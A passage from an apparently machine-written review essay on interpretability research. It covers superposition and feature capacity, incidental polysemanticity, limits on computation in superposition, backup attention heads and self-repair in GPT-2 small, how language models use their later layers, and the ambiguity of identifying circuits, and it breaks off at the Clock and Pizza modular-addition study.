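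Networks with more features follow the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. This is called superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition.

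Elhage and colleagues describe the outcome as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. They calculated the loss of three candidate codes for two features in one dimension, then compared the results with trained networks across different levels of feature sparsity and relative importance. Training mostly produced the code with the lowest loss, and the code changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied. This is good evidence that gradient descent can use width well in very small networks, but they say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

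Sharing neurons also makes a network easier to attack, though this hardly affects the training loss. An attacker can add small amounts of many features to an input so that their interference accumulates at a single output. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks' vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. Sharing is therefore efficient for the inputs the network was trained on, where many features are rarely active together.

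### The price of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as something that features compete for. They define the capacity of feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²,

where *w*ᵢ is the feature's direction, the dot product *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ measures how far two directions overlap, and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature whose direction overlaps no other has a capacity of 1. Two features that share one dimension with weights of 1 and −1 have 1/2 each, and five in a pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

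In the best allocation of capacity, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal gain, which is the fall in loss from a little extra capacity. If one feature's marginal gain were higher than another's, moving some capacity to it from the other would lower the loss. A feature whose marginal gain is below the shared value even at zero capacity gets none, and a feature whose marginal gain is still above it at a capacity of 1 gets a whole dimension.

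The common marginal gain plays the same role for width that *λ* played in the comparison of strategies A, B and C, but no experimenter sets it. It follows from the number of features and the number of dimensions available to them. Width is a hard limit here, with no penalty in the objective, so Lieder and Griffiths would call the marginal gain an opportunity cost.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the allocation exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The task is to output Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The result depends on the features' kurtosis *k*, which is the average fourth power of a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. It is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. If *k* is above 3, the best capacity is

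*C*ᵢ = [(*k* − 1)*v*ᵢ/*λ* − 2] / (*k* − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1, where *λ* takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. For example, take *k* = 11 and four features of importance 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 that compete for two dimensions. Then *λ* is 1, and the allocation is as follows:

| Importance | Capacity | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 2 |
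| 0.4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The marginal value of width is 2. With a third dimension, the feature of importance 0.8 would get a dimension to itself, the last two features would share one with capacities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the marginal value would fall to about 0.35. With a fourth dimension, no features would share, and the marginal value would be zero.

If the kurtosis is 3 or less, sharing never helps in this model. Extra capacity then doesn't become less valuable as a feature gets more of it, so the most important features get one dimension each and the others get none. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is active with probability *p*, and when active equals a fixed value or its negative equally often, has a kurtosis of 1/*p*. Sharing can therefore help such features only when *p* is below 1/3. The example in the table corresponds to *p* = 1/11.

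The exact threshold applies only to the squaring network, but Scherlis and colleagues found that the same pattern roughly predicted the behaviour of small trained networks with other activation functions. The principle of equal marginal gains is more general, requiring only that extra capacity never does harm and that some setting of the weights produces each allocation. In principle, we could use it to judge whether a neuron in Llama3-8B that favours results between 150 and 180 is a good use of capacity, but we would need to know how much every competing feature would lower the loss, which nobody has measured.

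### Width and loss in language models

If language models share dimensions because width is scarce, interference should account for part of their loss, and that part should shrink as they get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, first tested this in a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some common and some rare. They changed the training rule to pull every feature's direction towards a length of 1, which made the network represent nearly all of them. The loss then fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the width, for several quite different distributions of feature frequency. This happens because the error from interference is proportional to the squared overlaps between directions, which average about 1/*m* when many directions share *m* dimensions.

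When the network represented only the most common features, the loss depended instead on how often the features it left out occurred. Even with strong superposition, the 1/*m* rule failed if the frequencies were very uneven. When the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature was proportional to 1/*i*^*α*, the rule held for *α* up to about 1.5. For larger *α*, the loss fell faster. Liu and colleagues measured an *α* close to 1 for the tokens of ordinary text.

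They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output weights, which turn the last vector into logits. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens has to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions, so these directions must overlap. Their average squared overlap did fall roughly as 1/*m*. The researchers fitted the models' losses with

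*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + *L*₀,

where *C* is a constant and *L*₀ stands for everything that doesn't depend on model size, and estimated *a* at 0.91 ± 0.04. With this exponent, doubling the width removes 47 percent of the first term, compared with 50 percent for an exponent of 1.

The match is suggestive, but other causes could produce the same exponent. Larger models are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues can only suppose that the loss from processing in the layers falls at a similar rate. They mention an earlier theory that also predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m*, because wider networks average over a larger number of noisy copies of the same computation. As Shi and colleagues point out, the measurements cover only the output weights, so they don't show how the intermediate layers represent features.

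The overlaps are also poor evidence that training arranges features well, because randomly chosen directions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m* too. For 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible average is only 8 percent below that, so this measure barely distinguishes random directions from the best possible arrangement. In the toy model, which the researchers could examine more closely, the most strongly represented features were much closer to the best arrangement than random directions are.

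Weight decay favoured the circuit that needed less norm in modular addition, but in the toy model, saving norm conflicted with using width efficiently. At the same width, networks that represented more features had a lower loss, but weight decay reduced the number they represented. Each additional feature needs a direction with a length of about 1, which adds about 1 to the squared weight norm, so networks save norm by leaving features out. Language models show strong superposition without any special rule to encourage it. Liu and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that the cross-entropy loss plays a part.

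### Sharing when there is room to spare

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Because the initial weights are random, one neuron may happen to respond more strongly than any other to both dogs and aeroplanes. Training tends to build on these initial responses, and a penalty that favours few active neurons, or noise added during training, can then keep both features on that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as an additional cause that can operate alongside scarcity.

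Features could share neurons by chance even when many neurons are free. If each of 100 features lands on one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. On average, about five pairs will share, although at least 900 neurons remain free. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number of sharing pairs falls to about 0.5.

In the simplest version of the experiment, no input contains two features at once. Two features can then share a neuron with opposite signs and cause no error, as in the table for two features in one dimension, so training creates no pressure to separate them. If they often appeared together, the errors would probably push them apart, at least where a neuron was free.

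Incidental sharing is accidental in that no shortage of neurons explains it and different starting weights could have avoided it. But it isn't necessarily wasteful, because if neurons are plentiful and the two features never occur together, giving each its own neuron would not lower the loss.

Neurons can also look polysemantic for other reasons. If two features have perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although the features don't interfere with each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, adds that dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) can lead a network to spread each feature over several neurons as a safeguard. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs merely contain the same word in different senses. Human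 judgement is also unreliable here. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and others, who found coherent-looking patterns about as often in the inputs that most activate a random direction as in those that most activate a trained neuron.

### Which cause is at work?

The clearest way to tell scarcity from chance is to make the layer wider than the number of features. If features share neurons because width is scarce, sharing should stop once every useful feature can have its own dimension. If they share by chance, sharing should continue and become rarer only gradually, as it does between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons in the example above. Widening the layer should also lower the loss if width was scarce, but separating features that shared by chance may not change it.

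Nobody knows how many features a language model has. Researchers estimate the number with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions in a very long list. For the model Claude 3 Sonnet, one such list had 34 million directions, of which about 12 million were ever active. This far exceeds the width of any layer, but the experimenter chooses the length of the list, and one feature can appear on it several times. The researchers who released a large collection of these lists for Google's Gemma 2 models warned that finding 30 million directions would not prove that 30 million features exist.

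A 2023 study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and others, described by Shi and colleagues, gives some support to the idea that features share neurons. In early layers, single neurons responded to a compound word and also to unrelated sequences of words. For one compound, adding up the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations. This is what we would expect if a feature were spread over several shared neurons, but the study was not designed to show that there were more features than neurons.

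Changing the number of neurons is a more direct test. According to Shi and colleagues, Kong and others (2026) split neurons into several smaller ones without changing the number of non-zero weights. On Boolean logic problems, the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy rose, most where many features had shared a neuron. This suggests that a shortage of neurons had limited accuracy. Splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, so the benefit came mainly from having more neurons rather than from how the features were divided among them.

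Scarcity and chance also lead to different predictions about which features share neurons. If scarcity is the cause, sharing depends on the features' importance and sparsity, so the most important features should each have their own dimension whatever the starting weights. Importance should matter much less if the cause is chance. Shi and colleagues found no study that measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. Lecomte and colleagues ask for measurements of how much performance a network would lose if its neurons were less polysemantic.

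### Storing features and computing with them

So far, the task has been to store features and read them back. A layer can do this for an enormous number of features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a network also has to compute new features from old ones, which is much more demanding.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied how far sharing can go in computation. In their main task, the inputs are features that are either on or off, with only a few on at a time, and each output is the AND of a particular pair. Inputs and outputs both have to share dimensions. Let *F* be the number of outputs and *n* the number of neurons. Up to constant factors, they proved the following:

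| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Neurons needed to compute *F* features | at least √(*F* log *F*) |
| Neurons that are enough | √*F* × log *F* |
| Bits of parameters needed | at least *F* log *F* |
| Parameters that are enough | *F* (log *F*)² |
| Features that *n* neurons can compute | at most *n*²/log *n* |

Computing *F* features requires Ω(√(*F* log *F*)) neurons and Ω(*F* log *F*) bits, so *n* neurons can compute at most O(*n*²/log *n*) features. Ignoring the constants, 1,000 neurons could compute about 100,000 features. That is far more than one per neuron, but far fewer than the exponential number that the same neurons could store.

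The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose one architecture, with the right parameters, must be able to produce any 1,000 given ANDs in any order. There are 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible orders, and each needs a different setting of the parameters, so the parameters must hold about 8,530 bits. If the network has a single *n* × *n* table of weights with one bit per weight, then *n*² must be at least 8,530, so the network needs at least 93 neurons. Adler and Shavit show that the bound has the same form if the network may make some mistakes.

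The argument applies to an architecture that can be set up for any task in a large family, and a single fixed task can require fewer resources. For instance, Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that makes the ANDs of all pairs of inputs available at once. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of inputs 3 and 8, one averages all the neurons connected to both. Other inputs that are on sometimes activate these neurons too, but the errors mostly stay small if few inputs are on. The proof does not guarantee savings at realistic sizes, because with a million inputs, one factor in its formula for the width is about 25 billion.

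Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random layers already make all these ANDs readable. Reading a computed feature out of a trained network therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that later layers use it.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Training may not find shared circuits even where they exist. In an early example where it did, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of many sparse features, with fewer neurons than features. A separate circuit for each feature would need two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. The trained network instead shared neurons among features. When one neuron raised the output of an unrelated feature, another neuron pushed that output back below zero, and the output's ReLU set it to zero.

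Later experiments on a similar task led to a dispute, which Shi and colleagues review. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to output ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 sparse features. One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so the obvious solution gets 50 features right and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss, and Braun and colleagues concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

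Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to something else. The network received its features in a randomly mixed form, and a bypass carried this mixture around the neurons to the output. They showed that the task was mathematically the same as training a plain network on the target

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*,

where *M* is a table of weights that mixes the features slightly. A network could therefore beat the obvious solution by fitting some of the mixing term. When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a network that they had first trained with mixing. When they varied the strength of the mixing between 0 and 0.08, the advantage was greatest near 0.03. The curves come from single runs, and a solution they built by hand to explain the advantage has the right shape but doesn't match the trained network's loss. The control with *M* at zero is nevertheless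 strong evidence that the original loss did not show what Braun and colleagues took it to show.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the bypass and varied the loss. With squared error, the network again computed half of the functions and dropped the rest. The standard deviation of the error across features was 0.999 times the mean, and it would equal the mean if half of the errors were zero and the other half were equal. When they raised the error to a power between 2.5 and 8 instead, this ratio fell to between 0.028 and 0.046. The network then computed all 100 functions about equally well, though imperfectly, and the result hardly varied across ten seeds.

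A made-up example shows why the power matters. Suppose a network can either get half of its functions exactly right and be off by 1 on the others, or be off by 0.75 on all of them.

| Power of the error | Average loss if half are dropped | Average loss if all share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Dropping half of the functions gives a lower squared error, while sharing neurons gives a lower fourth-power error, because the fourth power penalizes a few large errors more heavily than many moderate ones.

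Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that the network trained with the fourth power spreads every feature over 5 to 7 neurons, so that 10 to 12 features share each neuron. When they copied one feature's activation pattern onto a second feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. A version of the network described by only three numbers had 1.13 times the original's loss, while the obvious solution had 28 times the original's loss. Sharing neurons does make the network less accurate, since its outputs are on average only about 81 percent as steep as they should be.

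A network with the same 50 neurons and 100 features may or may not learn to share neurons between features, depending on the loss. Width was equally scarce under both losses, so it is hard to infer how scarce width is from whether features share neurons. Squared error does not always favour dropping features, because it was enough to produce sharing in the storage experiments of Elhage and colleagues, so what a network learns depends on the task as well as the loss.

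Dropping half of the functions may be the best way to minimize squared error, or training may have missed a better solution. One test would be to rescale the shared code learned with the fourth-power loss and measure its squared error. If that error were lower than that of the network trained on squared error, then training did miss a better solution. Language models use cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, so we can't infer directly from either result what they should do.

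### What sharing saves

Sharing neurons lets a layer of a given width represent more features, but it doesn't necessarily save parameters. In the toy model, every stored feature needs its own list of *m* weights, whether or not its direction overlaps others. An output table for 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions likewise has 4,096 weights per token, or about 205 million in total. The bound of *F* log *F* bits for computation applies however the features share neurons.

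A wide network can instead give every feature its own neuron and use very few connections. A neuron that computes an AND needs connections to two inputs. With 1,000 inputs, specifying those two takes about 20 bits, so 1,000 ANDs take about 20,000 bits. The total again grows as *F* log *F*. In this task, sharing neurons makes the network narrower but adds many connections, and the amount of information in the weights stays of the same order. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also distinguishes the number of neurons from the number of parameters. It trained a small network to compute the ANDs of all pairs, restricting only the number of neurons and allowing plenty of parameters.

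Sharing also requires more precision. In the two-feature example, a dimension that stores one feature has to distinguish only 0 from 1, but a shared one has to distinguish −1, 0 and 1. If every activation lies between −*R* and *R* and the network can only distinguish values that differ by at least *δ*, a layer of width *m* has at most (1 + 2*R*/*δ*)^*m* distinguishable states, however the feature directions are arranged. Sparsity helps because it reduces the number of states the layer needs. Recording which 10 of a million features are on takes only about 178 bits, which would fit into twelve 16-bit numbers.

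However, an ordinary layer could not read such a compact record. A network needs more width to read features when more of them are active at once, and how much more depends on the method it uses. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations need a width that grows only in proportion to that number, but they take many steps, so a network that had to run such a search would need less width but more layers.

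Sharing neurons between features saves no arithmetic within a fixed dense architecture, since the network computes every neuron anyway. It saves computation only compared with a larger dense network in which every feature has its own neuron.

This suggests a test in networks that use only some neurons for each input. If computation were the only limit and idle neurons required none, dedicated neurons would require no more computation than shared ones and would cause no interference. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only part of the network, should have less superposition than dense ones. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests this directly.

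## Do backup components and little-used layers show waste?

When researchers switch off important parts of a language model, its output sometimes hardly changes, because other parts take over. A network short of capacity shouldn't leave such backups idle. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces the model's ability to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and three name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

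Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average. Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of all three name movers with averages from sentences about unrelated people, and the difference fell by only 5 percent. They identified eight other heads that now did most of the copying and called them backup name movers.

The eight backup heads behaved differently from one another before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers, and two copied both names equally. The other two mostly copied "John", the wrong answer here, and one of those two seemed to copy the subject of a clause, whatever that subject was. At least some of the heads therefore seem to have functions besides backup.

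### Why the output survives

Researchers call this self-repair and measure it by comparing two effects. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the right answer's lead. Its total effect is how far the lead falls when the head is removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name movers add 4 to the lead, the backups add 0.5 and some opposing heads subtract 2, which leaves a lead of 2.5. Without the name movers, the backups might add 1.5 and the opposing heads subtract only 0.2, for a lead of 1.3. The name movers' direct effect is then 4, but their total effect is 1.2. Of the 2.8 difference, only the extra 1 from the backups looks like backup. The other 1.8 comes from the opposing heads subtracting less.

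Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair, because switching off random parts during training favors networks that can work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, though it may have added to it in GPT-2. On prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete played, switching off one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer. The researchers also found that late layers of neurons normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, and that they lowered it less when the attention layer was switched off.

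Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, switched off single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it. One is the normalization before the output: if removing a head shortens the final vector from 10 to 8, normalization enlarges everything left in it by a quarter. The other is a small set of neurons that partly cancel a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. They also suggest, more speculatively, that each layer makes a small correction to the prediction so far, so later layers would also correct some of the damage from removing a head.

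### Looking for heads that matter only after damage

A perfect backup is invisible in an intact network, because switching it off changes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore switch off each candidate head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen set of heads *S*. A candidate *u* gets the score

score(*u*) = effect of removing *u* when *S* is already gone − effect of removing *u* alone,

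where the effect is the size of the resulting change in the model's logits, with more weight on tokens that the intact model considers probable. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero.

They tested the method on the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed. With the three name movers as *S*, a randomly chosen backup had a 0.941 probability of outranking a randomly chosen other head. The best method that uses only the intact network reached 0.665, and chance is 0.5. On average, a backup still ranked below about 8 of the 133 other heads. To check whether any damage of similar size would have the same effect, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. With those sets as *S*, the probability was 0.40.

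In their tests, removing the name movers reduced the right name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29 (11 percent). When they also held the eight listed backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups couldn't respond to the loss, the lead fell by another 0.57. When they instead held the eight heads with the highest scores, the drop was 0.90, so the original list probably missed some of the heads that compensate. Normalization explains little of this result, because the listed backups kept about 80 percent of their increase in importance when its scaling was fixed.

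The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In 11 of 12 further tests, the scores agreed at least slightly with how much repair each head did, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Counterweights in the intact network

The listed backups were already active before the ablation. Together they added 0.57 to the right name's lead, and their contribution rose to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) goes further and argues that apparent self-repair comes from components that constantly counteract others, so removing one side makes the other look newly active.

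They gave four language models with seven to nine billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked whether each was true. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57 percent of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues didn't simply switch the core off. They set it to a series of values, or doses, written *λ*. At *λ* = 1 the core has its normal activation, at −1 it has its activation for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. For each later component *r*, they measured how much it contributed to the right verdict at each dose, and they found roughly a straight line:

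*E*ᵣ(*λ*) = ownᵣ + *γ*ᵣ*λ*.

The slope *γ*ᵣ is negative for a counterweight, which contributes more as the core weakens, and positive for a relay, which passes the core's signal on. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, ownᵣ is about −0.22 and *γ*ᵣ about −0.73. This neuron lowers the right verdict's lead by 0.95 in the intact model and by 0.22 with the core at the halfway point. An experimenter who recorded only the change would see a gain of 0.73 and might call it repair, although the neuron still lowers the lead.

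Ordinary ablation can be misleading here because it applies an unknown dose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. Setting it to 0 puts it below its value for false statements. Measured from the midpoint of 2, this is a dose of −2 for a true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and a dose of 2 for a false statement, which doubles it.

Of 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so this ratio may not hold for the whole network. The straight lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at intermediate doses left out of the fit. A slightly curved line fitted those doses better, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The experiments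 therefore support a gradual response more strongly than an exactly linear one.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test in GPT-2 small by weakening two of the name movers. All ten later heads they could test had negative slopes, seven of them reliably. One head had a slope of −0.89, more than twice the size of the other nine combined. Wang and colleagues had already found that this head lowers the model's score for the correct name.

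A negative slope is consistent with two kinds of "counterweight" head, and the difference matters for judging waste. When the name movers weaken, the head may oppose the right answer less or help it more. As a group, the backups that Gong and colleagues measured fit the second description, since they helped both before and after the name movers were weakened. In both studies, the response grows gradually with the damage and many of the components involved are active in the intact network, which weakens the case that they are spare parts.

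Having one head write a name while another erases part of it may also seem wasteful. Wang and colleagues suggest that the opposing heads hedge against confident mistakes, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily. If a model choosing between two answers is right 90 percent of the time, its average loss is 0.47 when it always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, and 0.33 when it gives 0.90. But weaker name movers would also lower the model's confidence, and would need less weight norm. The opposing heads are worth having only if they do something that weaker name movers couldn't, such as lowering confidence mainly where the model tends to be wrong. None of these experiments measures whether they do.

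### When a backup pays for itself

A true backup is worth having if the chance of failure times the loss it avoids is greater than the reduction in loss the same capacity could achieve by doing something else. If the name movers fail 10 percent of the time and a backup then lowers the loss by 0.5, the backup lowers the loss by 0.05 on average. Keeping those heads as a backup is wasteful if they could lower the average loss by 0.08 doing something else, but not if they could lower it by only 0.02.

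Attention heads don't break down in normal use, but dropout could count as a failure. If dropout switched off each head independently 10 percent of the time, all three name movers would be missing once in a thousand cases. A backup that helped only in those cases would be worth 0.0005. A backup that responds gradually would be worth more, because it would also help when a single name mover was missing.

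Backup heads may also help with unusual inputs. A name mover may miss a name in an oddly built sentence where a different head finds it, in which case the two heads would overlap only on easy sentences. An experiment on a single type of sentence can't show whether a head is redundant or specialized for other inputs. Wang and colleagues similarly say that training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when one studies only a small part of a model's task.

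Spare capacity isn't wasted if nothing else could use it. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, for example, an extra dimension had no value once every feature had its own. Leaving heads or neurons idle also saves no computation in a dense network.

Weight decay shrinks idle heads, so a head that keeps its weights is probably useful during training. But weight decay need not penalize duplication. A head multiplies its input by one set of weights and writes the result with another. In the simplest case, one head turns an input of 1 into an output of 1 with two weights of 1, whose squares sum to 2. Two heads that each produce 0.5 need four weights of √0.5, whose squares also sum to 2. Duplication adds a penalty only on the weights that determine where each head attends.

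A direct test would be to replace the backup heads in GPT-2 small with randomly initialized ones, continue training on ordinary text, and compare the result with an unaltered copy given the same extra training. If the altered model ended with a lower loss than the copy, the original heads were a poor use of capacity. If it only caught up, the result would suggest they were not, since training found no better use for that capacity.

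### What the later layers do

Whole layers can look as dispensable as heads. Gromov and others removed half of a language model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the effect on mathematics was larger. Lad and others found that models still work well after a layer is removed or two adjacent layers are swapped, except near the beginning and the end. According to Ahmad and colleagues, more recent work by Patrawala and others shows that layers reduce the effect of the ones just before them. If so, the next layer would have cancelled part of the removed layer's contribution anyway, so the damage from removing a layer is smaller than what that layer contributes.

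Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined what the layers contribute, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B and on ten mathematical word problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. The outputs changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but much less when it was in the second half. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the next token. Each late layer seems to adjust the prediction without using the others' results, much like the arithmetic rules in Llama3-8B.

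Csordás and colleagues also skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect at later ones. For most layers in the second half of the network, this changed hardly anything, so these layers don't produce intermediate results that later tokens use. The models didn't rely more on late layers for harder problems either. The average depth of the influential layers stayed the same across questions that need different numbers of reasoning steps and across mathematical problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. In a larger Qwen model, each layer resembled the layer at the same relative depth in a smaller one, as if the same computation had been stretched over more layers.

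Csordás and colleagues find it wasteful that models use half their layers to adjust probabilities, because only the few most probable tokens matter for most practical tasks. This is a fairer criticism of the training objective than of the network. Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities of improbable tokens too, so the late layers do what training rewards. A multiple-choice test only requires the right option to rank first, which may be why models can lose so many layers and still pass. Depth is still useful in practice. Among 132 open models, deeper ones performed better even after the researchers controlled for other aspects of scale.

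The training objective seems to affect how networks use their layers. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on mathematical problems and had some of them learn to predict only the answers, not the text of the questions, which is mostly unpredictable. In the few examples the researchers examined, these models used more of their layers to work out the answer. They were also more accurate on problems longer than those in training, scoring 48 percent rather than 41 with ordinary transformers, and 63 percent rather than 36 with a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. Learning to predict unpredictable text may therefore take up layers that a model could have used for calculation.

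Two kinds of waste remain possible. First, layers that don't need each other's results could run at the same time, so a network with fewer, wider layers might do the same work in fewer steps with a similar number of parameters. This waste would come from the designers' choice of architecture, not from the solution that training found. Second, when a trained model reads a prompt, it predicts the next token at every position, and the software discards all but the last prediction. If the late layers serve only the current prediction, almost half of the computation on a long prompt contributes nothing to the answer. Training does need that computation, because the loss counts the prediction at every position.

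### Which circuit should we count?

Judging whether a circuit wastes resources requires knowing which parts belong to it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria identify a single circuit. They trained networks small enough to check every possible part, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR. Many parts of this network reproduced its behaviour without error when everything else was switched off. The activations of a single part can also perfectly fit more than one description in logical steps. XOR, for example, can be described as "one or the other, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

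This makes a circuit's cost ambiguous. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Suppose each has three neurons. Three common ways of measuring the circuit then give three different answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many neurons are enough for the behaviour? | 3 |
| How many neurons take part in it? | 6 |
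| How much worse does the model get without one of the circuits? | Not at all |

A reader could cite the first number as evidence that the network is efficient and the other two as evidence that it is wasteful.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same problem in language models. In their main task, the model had to continue a sequence from earlier in the prompt, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They used a standard automatic method that removes the connections with the least effect on the output and keeps the rest as the circuit. They applied it to five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using five sets of tokens, four of which ranged from rare to common. Three runs for each model and token set produced 75 circuits.

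The circuits for rare tokens contained more connections, but the extra connections were not specific to rare tokens, so the difference in size doesn't show that copying rare tokens takes more resources. Connections that the method found for one set of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most sets were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same kind of tokens produced different circuits that did the same job.

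The test could have missed differences of about one to three percentage points of accuracy, but it could detect large ones. When Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, the same procedure found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

Makou and colleagues compare the extra connections to Gould and Lewontin's spandrels, but regard them as by-products of the search for a circuit. A circuit can therefore look untidy because of the researchers' method, even if the network is tidy. Many studies also keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search had removed. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can thus look both small and sufficient because the count leaves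 out many of the connections it uses.

Comparing whole networks avoids having to choose between circuits. Researchers could remove heads, neurons or layers, retrain what remains, and find how few are needed to match the original network on the task and on everything else it does. The result would depend on how well the retraining went, but not on which of several equally good circuits a search happened to find.

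## Do separate training runs arrive at the same circuit?

Networks that start from different random weights should end up with the same circuit if resource use determines which circuit training finds, and with different circuits if the course of training determines it.

Whether separate runs arrive at the same circuit doesn't establish whether their circuits are efficient. Several circuits may use equally few resources, in which case runs can differ without any of them being wasteful. Runs can also agree on a wasteful circuit if they share something that leads to it, such as an optimizer or an easy shortcut early in training. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same kind of circular representations of numbers in three language models. All three had learned from text in which most numbers are in decimal notation, which could explain the agreement whether or not the representations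 save resources.

Agreement between runs is informative about efficiency only if we know what resources the alternative circuits would need. Modular addition is the best test case, because researchers have described several circuits for it and can work out some of their resource requirements.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Those with attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight used a different method, the Pizza.

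Both methods first place the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. To compute 8 + 6, the Clock adds the angles and gets 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of 2.

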